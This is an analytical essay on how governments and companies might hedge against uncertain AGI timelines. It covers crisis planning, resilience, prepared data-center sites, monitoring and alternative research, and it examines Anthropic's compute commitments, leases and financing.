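Skeptics complain of the opposite, that people can use the word "hedge" to justify almost any spending. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge the problem. If being unprepared could lead to enormous losses, a planner can defend each extra measure by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 and a safety program costs 5. The program pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by just 0.05 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so nobody can show that the program isn't worthwhile, and the same is true of a hundred others like it.

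The harms of too much caution are also harder to see. Rules adopted too early may favor big companies that can afford lawyers, or stop research that nobody will know about. In the worked example, someone who thinks early arrival is only 5% likely should wait, because waiting is worth 33 on average and staging, the hedge, is worth 22.5.

Skeptics should be especially wary of claims that an investment is useful in every future. Sarma and colleagues say that support for research, talent and infrastructure should continue regardless of the forecasts. That is convincing for engineers and basic research, which keep their value for decades, but less so for a data center whose chips could be obsolete before AGI arrives.

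Losses from hedging can also add up through repetition. If AGI always seems to be a few years away, a planner may keep renewing the staged investment. In the example, staging yields 20 less than waiting whenever AGI comes late. Five renewals would therefore yield 100 less than waiting, which equals the regret from going all in once.

A trigger for scaling down would limit this cost. For example, a government might agree now to halve its extra spending if independent studies at two leading companies found no further acceleration by the end of 2029. Webster wants a strategy that can shrink as well as grow but doesn't name an event that should cause it to shrink. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers, both for the case where AI arrives sooner than expected.

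## What would a government do to hedge?

A government can begin hedging without knowing when AGI might arrive, but it needs to know how much each measure would cost and which future it would help in. Most of the detailed proposals come from American think tanks.

| Measure | Future in which it helps most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis plans | AGI or a serious AI accident comes early | Officials' time |
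| Resilience | Accidents or attacks are common, whenever AGI comes | Backup systems that usually sit idle |
| Adoption of existing AI | AGI comes late or never | Training and equipment, and more exposure to AI failures |
| Prepared data-center sites | AGI comes sooner than the government had planned for | Money and grid connections tied up in empty buildings |
| Monitoring | The government has to change its plans | Expert staff |
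| Research on other methods | Today's methods stop improving | Money for ideas that may fail |

### Plans for an early shock

The cheapest measure is a written plan for an AI crisis. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, use recent history to argue for one. George W. Bush's administration meant to reduce American commitments abroad until the September 11 attacks. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew the United States back in, and the Biden administration wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Russia before Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but they mostly hadn't planned for the worst outcomes and had to improvise. Chorev and Predd think AI could force similar improvisation this decade, so they want even leaders who expect little of AI to make plans.

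RAND has tested how people might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in one set of exercises prioritized fast analysis of AI and cyber incidents, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written beforehand. The emergency was invented, so the exercises can't show that the plan would work in a real one.

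A plan must answer some legal questions. Jackson points out that firefighters clearly have the authority to cut power to a burning building, but it is much less clear who may disconnect a data center because an AI agent inside it is disrupting the local power grid. The operator might not know which customer's agent is responsible. A city can decide in advance who has this authority, which would take some lawyers' time. Jackson also wants data centers to be able to shut off one customer without shutting off everyone.

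The usual objection to hedging is that governments rarely pay to prepare for events that may never happen. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the former secretary of the navy blames American security agencies' lack of preparation for AI on present bias and slow adaptation. Voters make this worse. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Even the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

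This objection is hard to answer for a large program whose only purpose is to prepare for AGI, but it is weaker for measures that are useful anyway. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), from the American think tank Institute for Progress, includes only measures that are cheap or clearly beneficial even if AI never automates its own research. One is to spend $80 million a year on genetic sequencing of samples from travelers, wastewater and clinics, which could detect a natural epidemic as well as a pathogen designed with AI. For measures with no second use, a government can at least have a plan and a draft law ready, since the money may become available right after the first serious scare.

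### Surviving accidents and attacks

Jackson's case for resilience starts with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated, tightly connected systems because failures combine in ways that no designer foresaw. Companies are now adding fast-acting AI agents to such systems, so Jackson expects regular AI accidents, most of them far short of a catastrophe. These accidents could let a slower but more careful country overtake the leader.

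To illustrate this, Jackson assumes the runner-up's losses from accidents are just 5% lower than the leader's. How much that helps depends on how large those losses are. Suppose AI brings each country 10 units of benefit a year and the runner-up starts two years late.

| Leader's accident costs per year | Years until the runner-up's total gain is larger |
|---|---|
| 4 | 62 |
| 7 | 19 |
| 9 | 6 |

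In the last row, the leader keeps 1 unit a year and the runner-up keeps 1.45, so the runner-up soon makes up for its late start. In the first row, the leader keeps 6 and the runner-up 6.2, and catching up takes a lifetime. Resilience also costs money. At 0.3 units a year, the runner-up would need about 15 years to catch up in the last row and would never catch up in the first. Jackson's argument is therefore strong if accidents are frequent and expensive, but weak if AI mostly works.

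Many of Jackson's measures concern how people use AI. A company can cap the number of orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't turn one order into thousands. A water utility can keep the manual controls that AI was supposed to replace, though it then has to keep people who know how to use them. Companies will tend to spend too little on these measures, because a careless supplier's failure can still harm a careful firm. This is a good reason for governments to set standards or adjust liability and insurance rules.

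Resilience against a hostile state needs other measures. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and develop defenses against rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to get through the transition to AGI without a war, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

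In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a similar strategy and lists steps such as hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the AI industry. The reasoning comes from nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, neither superpower could gain by striking first, because enough of the other's weapons would survive to strike back. Similarly, a rival would have less reason to attack American data centers if the attack couldn't stop American AI.

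Hardening AI projects against sabotage conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because the threat of sabotage works only if the projects are vulnerable. Mazarr doesn't think the threat is credible, because neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious moment to attack. Hardening seems the better choice for a country that wants to avoid a crisis, but it would also protect a project that everyone else had good reason to fear.

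Dispersal makes backup capacity cheaper. Insuring against the loss of a site doubles the cost if one site does all the work, but adds only 20% if five sites share it, because a sixth is enough. But spreading chips out makes it harder to use them all to train one model. Bombing may also be the wrong threat to prepare for. Writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller accepts that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them. In that case China would send spies, and the United States would need better protection against theft more than thicker walls.

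The strategy also depends on how fast AI improves. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, which would give a resilient country time to adapt. If a leader instead made years of progress within months, a country could get through the transition undamaged and still end up far behind.

### Adoption and spare capacity

Wider use of existing AI is the main hedge against AGI coming late or never. Jeffrey Ding proposes a national strategy for this in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, and his history of great powers makes the general case for spreading technology. A hospital that learns to use today's models benefits even if they never get much better. Businesses would pay for most of the adoption, while the government would pay for its own systems and some of the training. Wider use would help less if AGI came early, although people who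 already use AI could probably switch to a stronger model faster. Each new use also creates another place where the accidents Jackson describes could happen, so a country that adopts AI quickly needs to invest in resilience at the same time.

Adoption doesn't give a government the computing power for a sudden change of plan. Webster suggested preparing a site for a very large AGI project while following a slower strategy. This could be much cheaper than building everything. If a finished site costs $10 billion and the buildings are 35% of that, as in Google's recent spending, a government could put up the buildings for $3.5 billion and leave out the computers. Keeping the empty site would then cost $175 million a year in interest at 5%. If AGI came ten years later than expected, a government that had installed the computers at the start would have $6.5 billion of outdated equipment.

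An empty data center would still need chips, and everybody would want chips in an emergency. The government would therefore have to pay a chipmaker for a contract that gives it early delivery. The government would also be reserving electricity that other people want. One solution is to let factories use the power in the meantime if they agree to give it up at short notice.

### When a hedge alarms a rival

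*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that one country's reasonable hedge can look like aggression to another. Spare compute is an obvious case, because a foreign intelligence agency that photographs the empty site might reasonably conclude that the United States is about to speed up its AI development sharply.

How alarming a measure is depends on how much more likely a sprinting country is to take it than a hedging one. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States is preparing to sprint, and that a sprinting country would be 90% likely to build spare data centers and a hedging country 40% likely. After seeing the data centers, China should raise its estimate of a sprint to 36%, so its confidence that the United States will hold back falls from 80% to 64%. In the RAND model of two countries, with a shared loss of 40, China needs 71% confidence to hold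 back itself, so it would speed up even if the United States were only hedging.

Monitoring wastewater for pathogens wouldn't have this effect, because sprinting and hedging countries are about equally likely to do it. A government can also change the signal. Suppose it lets China confirm that the buildings contain no chips, and China thinks that a sprinting country would do this only 20% of the time and a hedging one still 40%. China's estimate of a sprint would then fall to 11%, so the same buildings would now reassure it. This works only if China can check what is inside, and verification is a problem for any agreement between the two countries.

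Mazarr would combine resilience with reassurance. The United States would formally promise not to attack other countries' AI projects, and would use new AI-based abilities with restraint. Mazarr admits that promises alone wouldn't be enough because there is too little trust. The United States would also keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and Chinese officials may not see much difference between this and racing.

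The case for tighter security is more mixed. A chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues suggests that the United States and China might each want the other to guard its AI well, just as each wants the other's nuclear weapons kept safe from terrorists. But secrecy also hides how far a project has got. The two countries could reduce this problem by testing secure chip designs in the open scientific literature while still guarding the models themselves.

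Some measures on Fist and colleagues' low-regret list would be much harder to present as a hedge. They want tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which they think could raise the American advantage in compute from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold. They estimate that, with better protection against copying and theft, the American lead could grow from about eight months to more than two years. They argue that a longer lead would leave more time to deal with the risks of automated AI research. It might, but China would see a country trying to win and could respond by speeding up or by building its own chip industry faster. The United States would probably regret these controls if they persuaded a hesitant China to race.

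### Watching AI at home and abroad

A staged plan depends on good monitoring. At home, the natural place to do that monitoring is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, slightly less than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invest in an hour. They also want it to have a staff of 184, some of them working inside AI companies.

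Staff inside the companies matter because public tests miss what a company does with models it hasn't released. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using models internally and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But an incident report covers something that has already gone wrong and won't necessarily show that research has doubled in speed, so Fist and colleagues also urge companies to publish what they know about AI automating its own development. They don't want a law to force this, so the most useful warning depends on companies that have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

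Executive Order 14409 sets up classified tests of AI models and a "trusted partner" status. One proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticizes the lack of established criteria for who qualifies. The proposal would use federally funded research centers as outside assessors, which would make the results easier to trust.

Monitoring China is harder. Fist and colleagues would have intelligence agencies look for unreported data centers with satellite images and infrared sensors, and track where chips go. This could give a fairly good upper limit on what a Chinese project could do, because the chips it has limit how much computing it can do, but it would reveal much less about what the project is doing.

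In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, participants debated what would happen if China reached AGI first, and they wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether that would give China a lasting advantage. Counting chips helps only a little. The government would also need people who understand how fast American companies could copy the breakthrough, and it could learn some of that now by studying how those companies have copied one another.

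### Research beyond large language models

A country that took all of these measures could still be exposed if AGI arrived through a method its companies had neglected. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a CSET report, warned that this could happen to the United States. It described a "monoculture" in which American companies had put so much money into large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, that other research was struggling for attention.

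China was building language models too, but many of its leading scientists doubted that these would be enough. Huang Tiejun, a founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, described three possible routes: models trained on huge amounts of data, "embodied" models that learn by acting in the world, and models that imitate the brain. Zhu Songchun, who runs another Beijing institute, compared China's progress on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal was to reach the moon. In 2023 the Beijing city government called for new paths to general AI, including brain-like systems, and in 2024 the city's Haidian District issued a three-year plan for embodied AI.

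Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese papers from 2021 onward that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 78, rejected 15 as off topic and picked out 24 that dealt with the weaknesses of language models. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers took those weaknesses seriously, but it doesn't show that China was more diversified than the United States, because the search covered only papers with mainly Chinese authors. Several of the 24 papers also try to improve language models rather than replace them. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, co-wrote one of these. Both companies later built some of China's best language models.

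CSET advised Washington to fund research on several approaches and to follow Chinese work through open sources. In a later comment, it added that China was pursuing AGI and wide adoption at the same time. Embodied AI could serve both goals, since a robot working in a factory also collects data from the physical world.

Progress since then has badly damaged part of the argument. Hannas and colleagues wrote that language models had no core "reasoning engine" and that there was no theoretical basis for expecting reasoning to emerge. Zhu said the models lacked mathematical reasoning. AI built on language models has since solved a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of other open questions in mathematics. Developers achieved this partly by adding new training methods and tools, so a defender of the argument could say these are no longer pure language models. But the American companies reached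 these results by extending the approach the report told them not to rely on.

Other doubts have held up better. Several Chinese scientists mainly doubted that AI could learn continually from the physical world, and solving mathematics problems is little evidence that it can. AI is still weaker at open-ended work than at tasks with checkable answers. In 2026, Mazarr still thought superintelligence would probably need new approaches to training.

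Diversifying is also cheap. The US National Science Foundation has typically given its AI research institutes about $20 million each over five years, so ten institutes studying methods other than language models would cost about $200 million. Suppose that in early 2025 there was a 50% chance that language models would stop short of AGI, and that if they did, the institutes had a 5% chance of finding an alternative that the United States would otherwise have missed. The program would have been worthwhile if that alternative was worth more than $8 billion. If the chance of a stall has since fallen to 10%, the alternative would have to be worth more than $40 billion, which is still a low value for a route to AGI.

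The better objection to the program is that it may soon be unnecessary. If AI makes experiments much cheaper, companies will have more reason to try unusual designs themselves. But models failed to match a new human training technique in Epoch AI's test, which suggests that AI can't yet do this search reliably. A modest research program still makes sense, though the original warning that American companies were taking the wrong approach now looks much weaker.

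### China's portfolio and America's bet

More broadly, Ariel Levite and Athanasios Platias, writing for the Greek foreign-policy council CFIR, accuse the United States of "putting most of its eggs in one basket" by expecting AI to bring prosperity, military superiority and political power. China, by contrast, is investing in batteries, electric vehicles, robotics, shipbuilding, energy and biotechnology alongside AI. Many of these investments will still be useful if AI disappoints, and China will have factories in which to use AI if it succeeds.

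The charge is only partly fair to the American government. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) points out that the White House's AI plan doesn't mention AGI at all. Companies and their investors have made most of the bet, and the government could hedge by paying for what they neglect. But the public is still exposed to the bet. Levite and Platias note how heavily the American stock market depends on a few AI companies, and a crash would hurt even people who have never bought shares in those companies.

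China's portfolio carries risks too. Levite and Platias list misallocated money, overcapacity and political rigidity among them, and say nobody knows which approach will turn out better. Spending widely also leaves less for AI, which matters if AGI comes early and proves hard to copy. China's AI Plus policy calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but Jackson finds that neither China's strategy nor that of the United States treats such preparations as a way to gain an advantage over rivals.

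### Countries that can't lead

In an interview by Reed, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that a country that can't build frontier AI will by default suffer the economic disruption from AI while having no control over it and receiving little of the profit. His preferred hedge is for allies to make themselves hard to do without by supplying the American AI industry with data centers, advanced manufacturing and other inputs in exchange for access to its models. The Netherlands already has an unusually strong position because its company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips.

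This hedge fails if the United States decides to restrict access anyway. Leicht thinks the only true protection is for allied countries to build a frontier model of their own, which would cost about $500 billion. Few governments would pay that much for insurance, and the model might still be second-rate.

The European Union has chosen something far smaller. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told EU leaders in November 2026 that Europe plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centers, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. She estimated that technological sovereignty in general would cost €500 billion or more.

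The gigafactories would help most if copying is easy. Fist and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are about eight months behind the frontier. European companies and hospitals could run these models on European computers even if American cloud companies cut them off. But if the gigafactories rely on American chips, they offer little protection against Washington restricting chips as well. They also wouldn't give Europe a frontier model if copying became hard.

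Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, combines several cheaper hedges. It calls for at least 20 times as much public computing power for research by 2030, a unit to support British AI companies, and "AI Growth Zones" where data centers get permits and electricity faster. The government planned to open the first zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire, with 100 megawatts of capacity and later expand it to 500. This is similar to a prepared site, since Britain can stop at 100 if demand is lower than expected. Britain also has an AI Security Institute, which can test models that the country couldn't afford to build.

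Spending on resilience may give these countries the best return. Jackson notes that a country that stays out of the sprint has no development costs to recover and can learn from the leaders' mistakes. But staying out doesn't protect it from their accidents. A failure in an American or Chinese AI system could disrupt a British bank or a Dutch port, and a country that had adopted little AI would suffer the damage after gaining little from the technology.

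## How can a company hedge commitments that could bankrupt it?

Spending too early on AI wastes a government's money but can bankrupt a company. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's head, why the company wasn't buying far more compute, given that he had said AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could arrive within one to two years.

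Amodei said that a data center takes a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic had to decide at the start of 2026 how much compute it would have in 2027. The company's annualized revenue was then about $10 billion and had grown roughly tenfold in each of the previous two years.

| Growth from $10 billion at the start of 2026 | End of October 2026 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
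| Tenfold a year | $68 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Fivefold a year | $38 billion | $50 billion | $250 billion |

If Anthropic had trusted the first row, it might have ordered $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027. If revenue had then grown only fivefold a year, the company would have been $750 billion short in the first year. Amodei said that even revenue of $800 billion would mean bankruptcy, and that no hedge could prevent it. His claim is plausible, because the company would be short $200 billion a year before paying salaries, and by October 2026 it had raised only $141 billion in total (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

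Amodei was much more confident about the technology than about the revenue. Ma reports that he thought trillions in revenue might follow the country of geniuses after one or two years, but that the delay could be as long as five. Patel objected that a company with millions of AI geniuses wouldn't need to wait for customers, since it could use them to start its own businesses or improve its own AI. Amodei answered that research has diminishing returns, and asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion.

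"If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," Patel said. Amodei granted there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

One calculation can combine both points. Suppose a company that orders the trillion ends up worth 100 if demand arrives on time and nothing if it doesn't. A cautious company is worth 30 if demand arrives on time, because its bold rival has outgrown it, and 60 if demand is late, because the rival has failed and its chips are cheap. Ordering the trillion is then better only if the chance of demand arriving on time is above 46%. If the cautious company is instead worth nothing when demand arrives on time, the threshold falls to 38%. Patel's objection makes the big order more attractive, but a company still needs considerable confidence that demand will arrive on time.

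At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that he expects growth to be worse only about one time in ten (*Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, EconoTimes, 2026). If a company plans this way every year for five years, and the years are independent, it has a 41% chance that growth will fall below its plan at least once. It therefore needs reserves as well as a cautious forecast.

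### What became of Anthropic's revenue

Amodei had guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Instead, Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is above even the tenfold path.

The trillion-dollar order would probably still have been a mistake. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew 144% in the second quarter but 47% in the third, when it reached $17 billion. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow about 4.7-fold a year, slightly below Amodei's ruinous case. If that pace continued from October's $81 billion, revenue would reach about $490 billion at the end of 2027, less than half of what the order would cost. Anthropic also warned investors that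 growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

Anthropic nonetheless had $900.9 billion in commitments as of its November filing, nearly all for compute and the infrastructure around it. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The rest falls due between then and 2045.

A rough stress test shows how much danger this puts the company in. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its November share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its costs, excluding compute and a non-cash charge for charitable donations, were about $23 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $81 billion, Anthropic would lose about $13 billion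 in the first year and then $59 billion a year as larger commitments fell due, and its reserves would just about last until 2031. If revenue fell by half, the reserves would run out around the middle of 2029.

These estimates leave out new orders and assume that Anthropic couldn't get out of any existing ones. But they suggest that Anthropic could survive results well below expectations, while the hypothetical buyer of a trillion dollars of compute a year could not. Much of the difference is due to timing, since half of Anthropic's obligations come due after 2030.

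### Leases, cancellable contracts and flexible chips

Anthropic rents most of what it uses. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. Its chip leases from Broadcom run for five years, after which someone else has to find a use for the old chips.

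Renting saves a company from paying for a data center up front, but the company may still be unable to leave the contract. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined $630 billion of Anthropic's contracts and found that the company couldn't cancel 70% of that amount, so it would owe $441 billion even if the chips sat idle. Some of its contracts for power and buildings last 20 years, longer than several generations of chips, and make Anthropic pay fuel costs without any cap. Leases on these terms do little to hedge, because they bind the company much as buying a power station on credit would.

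The owners of the data centers and chips pass much of the risk on to Broadcom and Google. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing part of Anthropic's expansion, about $35 billion for Google-designed chips and $15.2 billion for buildings. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the chip debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Google has promised conditional support for the building loans if Fluidstack, the data-center company working for Anthropic, stops paying. Lenders therefore rely heavily on Broadcom and Google, so a failure at Anthropic would hurt two of its main suppliers before it hurt most of the banks.

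Staging the spending limits losses more directly. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, the company secures buildings and power early and orders most of the chips later, when it knows more about its needs. This is the same idea as a government's prepared site. It can delay most of the spending, since chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost by Tully's estimate.

Anthropic also rents compute that it can give up quickly. It has two agreements to rent chips from SpaceX, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can end them on 90 days' notice once initial periods finish in January and March 2027. If Anthropic lost its customers after that, it could end the agreements and save about $37 billion a year, and SpaceX would have to find another customer for the chips.

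Such flexibility is expensive. In the third quarter Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it told investors "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the short-term compute and the donation charge were the two main reasons the company went from an operating profit to a loss.

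Even if flexible compute costs 50% more, it is cheaper than a fixed contract for any capacity that the company expects to need less than two-thirds of the time. Anthropic could sensibly use long contracts for demand it is sure of and short ones for the rest. But SpaceX can cancel too, and would be most tempted to when compute is scarce and another customer offers more, so the hedge protects Anthropic much less in a boom than in a slump.

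For the same reason, the size of a company's cancellable contracts can be misleading. Anthropic told investors that about $213.8 billion of its commitments depended on conditions or came with rights to terminate. Some of those conditions concern the suppliers. For example, a $34.9 billion part of its deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on the building. Anthropic would then owe nothing for that part, but it also wouldn't get the chips, perhaps when it needed them to serve its customers.

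A company can partly protect itself by using the same chips for both serving customers and research. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of a company that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, so its profit is $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, the company needs $25 billion of compute to serve them and can move the other $25 billion to research. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has built software that assigns work among four families of chips at different cloud companies. This should make such moves easier, and it reduces Anthropic's dependence on any one supplier.

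The company in the example would still owe $100 billion and have revenue of only $75 billion. Flexible chips help it stay at the frontier, because it can use idle ones to train a better model, but they do little for its finances. A fall in demand could therefore speed up research until the company ran out of money.

### Investors, suppliers and customers

Selling new shares is the safest way to raise outside money for a company that might have misjudged when AI revenue will arrive. Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026 and then sold shares to the public in November. If the revenue arrives five years late, the shareholders may lose most of their investment, but they can't demand it back. Mowshowitz points out that by October the company had spent very little of what it had raised. It still had $131 billion on hand, so it could raise more while investors were enthusiastic,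 before it needed the money.

Money from suppliers has more conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, or promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for chips. The interest is normally 9% a year, and Anthropic adds it to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent would grow into a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years. The notes give Anthropic time if revenue is a year or two late, but they make a longer delay worse.

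Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. This is a sensible hedge for Google, but it gives Anthropic little protection, because the money might not come when sales are poor. A company that wants insurance needs funding it can draw on after bad news.

Taxpayers could bear some of the losses if a government decided that a failing company or its lenders were too important to lose. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might backstop the financing of AI chips, then withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, then at the White House, said there would be no federal bailout, but that promise could be hard to keep in a crisis. Households could also pay through their electricity bills. Anthropic has promised to cover any price increases that its data centers cause, including the cost of new grid equipment, but a bankrupt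 company might not be able to pay.

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic has a further buffer in its business customers, who he said are less fickle than consumers. At the end of September, existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But that was during a boom, and few have promised to stay. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that roughly 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

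Anthropic is therefore offering discounts to businesses that sign for several years and promise to spend a minimum amount. In June it had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver, a little over 1% of its current commitments. Every such contract moves some risk to the customer, which may end up paying for AI it doesn't need. Anthropic will need many of these contracts before its revenue from businesses is nearly as certain as its bills.

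### A lab, a cloud company and a customer

The same mistake can affect companies very differently. Suppose an AI lab and a cloud company each commit $90 billion a year to compute because they expect $100 billion of AI revenue, and only $50 billion arrives. Both lose $40 billion on AI. If the cloud company earns $60 billion from advertising and other businesses, it still makes a $20 billion profit. The lab has to borrow, sell shares at a low price or close. A business that only buys AI can cut its planned spending from $1 billion to $500 million.

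A cloud company can also rent unused chips to others, though it would get a poor price if the whole industry had too many.

Cloud companies can hedge by owning part of several competitors, an option that labs mostly lack. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, builds its own models and has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If its own models are second-rate, Microsoft can still sell its customers someone else's and receive part of the winner's profits.

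Owning shares in several labs protects a company if one lab beats the others, but not if AI in general earns less than investors hoped, because all the shares would fall together. The $5 billion is also only about 3% of the $170 billion that Microsoft plans to invest this year. Google is even more exposed to a single lab, and would lose in four ways at once if Anthropic failed. It owns part of Anthropic, expects about $121.3 billion from it for cloud services, supplies its chips and helps guarantee some of its buildings.

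Having suppliers as shareholders brings the lab both benefits and risks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own need for chips first, or learn about its plans from the compute it orders. Anthropic limits their influence by giving its strategic partners mainly non-voting shares, as described in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This keeps rivals from voting on Anthropic's business decisions, but they could still supply it with fewer chips.

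### How a business can avoid depending on one lab

A business that only buys AI is in the easiest position, as long as it doesn't lock itself into a long contract to get a discount. Suppose it does $100 of AI work a year at today's prices, and prices halve each year. If it pays as it goes, the same work costs $175 over three years. A three-year contract with a 30% discount and a minimum of $70 a year costs $210. Prices for a given level of ability have recently been falling much faster than by half each year, so such a contract makes sense mainly for a business that is sure its use of AI will grow.

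Using several suppliers protects a business against a price rise, a failed lab or a model that suddenly gets worse. In October 2025 Airbnb said that its customer-service agent used 13 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Most of the cost comes from testing, because instructions that work well with one model may fail with another. A business can send nearly all its work to the best supplier and keep a second ready by running the same tests on both every month.

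Two suppliers may have the same weak point. If two models are each unavailable 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both should be down at once only 0.01% of the time. But Anthropic runs some of its models on Google's chips and cloud, so a bank that keeps Google's Gemini as a backup for Claude could lose both to a single failure at Google.

A company can also protect itself by using open-weight models, which anyone can download, because it can keep using its own copy after the developer raises prices or goes bankrupt. Chinese companies make many of the best ones. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), their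 examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

The chairs presented this as a security risk. They warned that removing the models later would take years, and they want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their examples show that well-run companies think the models are good enough to use, but not how much those companies use them. A business that downloads a Chinese model to depend less on American labs could lose its government customers if Congress follows the chairs' advice.

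The sensible response depends on the business. A travel company with no government contracts risks fairly little by using a Chinese model for routine questions, if it could replace the model within weeks. A defense supplier or a power company would do better with an open-weight model from an American or European developer, even if that model is weaker. The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models, which would make this hedge safer for everyone.

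### Does hedging cost a company its place, or calm the boom?

Anthropic's record suggests that a lab can be fairly cautious and stay competitive. It planned for growth far below its recent rate, ran short of compute, and still grew faster than tenfold a year through October. It covered the shortage with expensive short-term contracts, and its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charge, fell from 19% to 15%. It probably lost some sales too. Losses from buying too little compute are much easier to recover from than bankruptcy.

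This example covers one company in one unusual year. The company was also only relatively cautious, since Amodei said it was buying about as much as the biggest players. It could make up the shortage only because SpaceX had chips to spare. A lab that plans to rent in an emergency relies on someone else having built too much, so the strategy gets weaker as more labs adopt it.

Some kinds of hedge would not reduce the boom even if every company used them. If a lab leases a $10 billion data center instead of building one, the landlord spends the $10 billion and total investment is unchanged. Investment could even rise, because each company feels safer when a partner holds some of the risk. Leases, guarantees and supplier loans mostly work like this. If the industry is already overinvesting, as the BIS model suggests, these hedges would spread the losses among more companies without reducing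 them.

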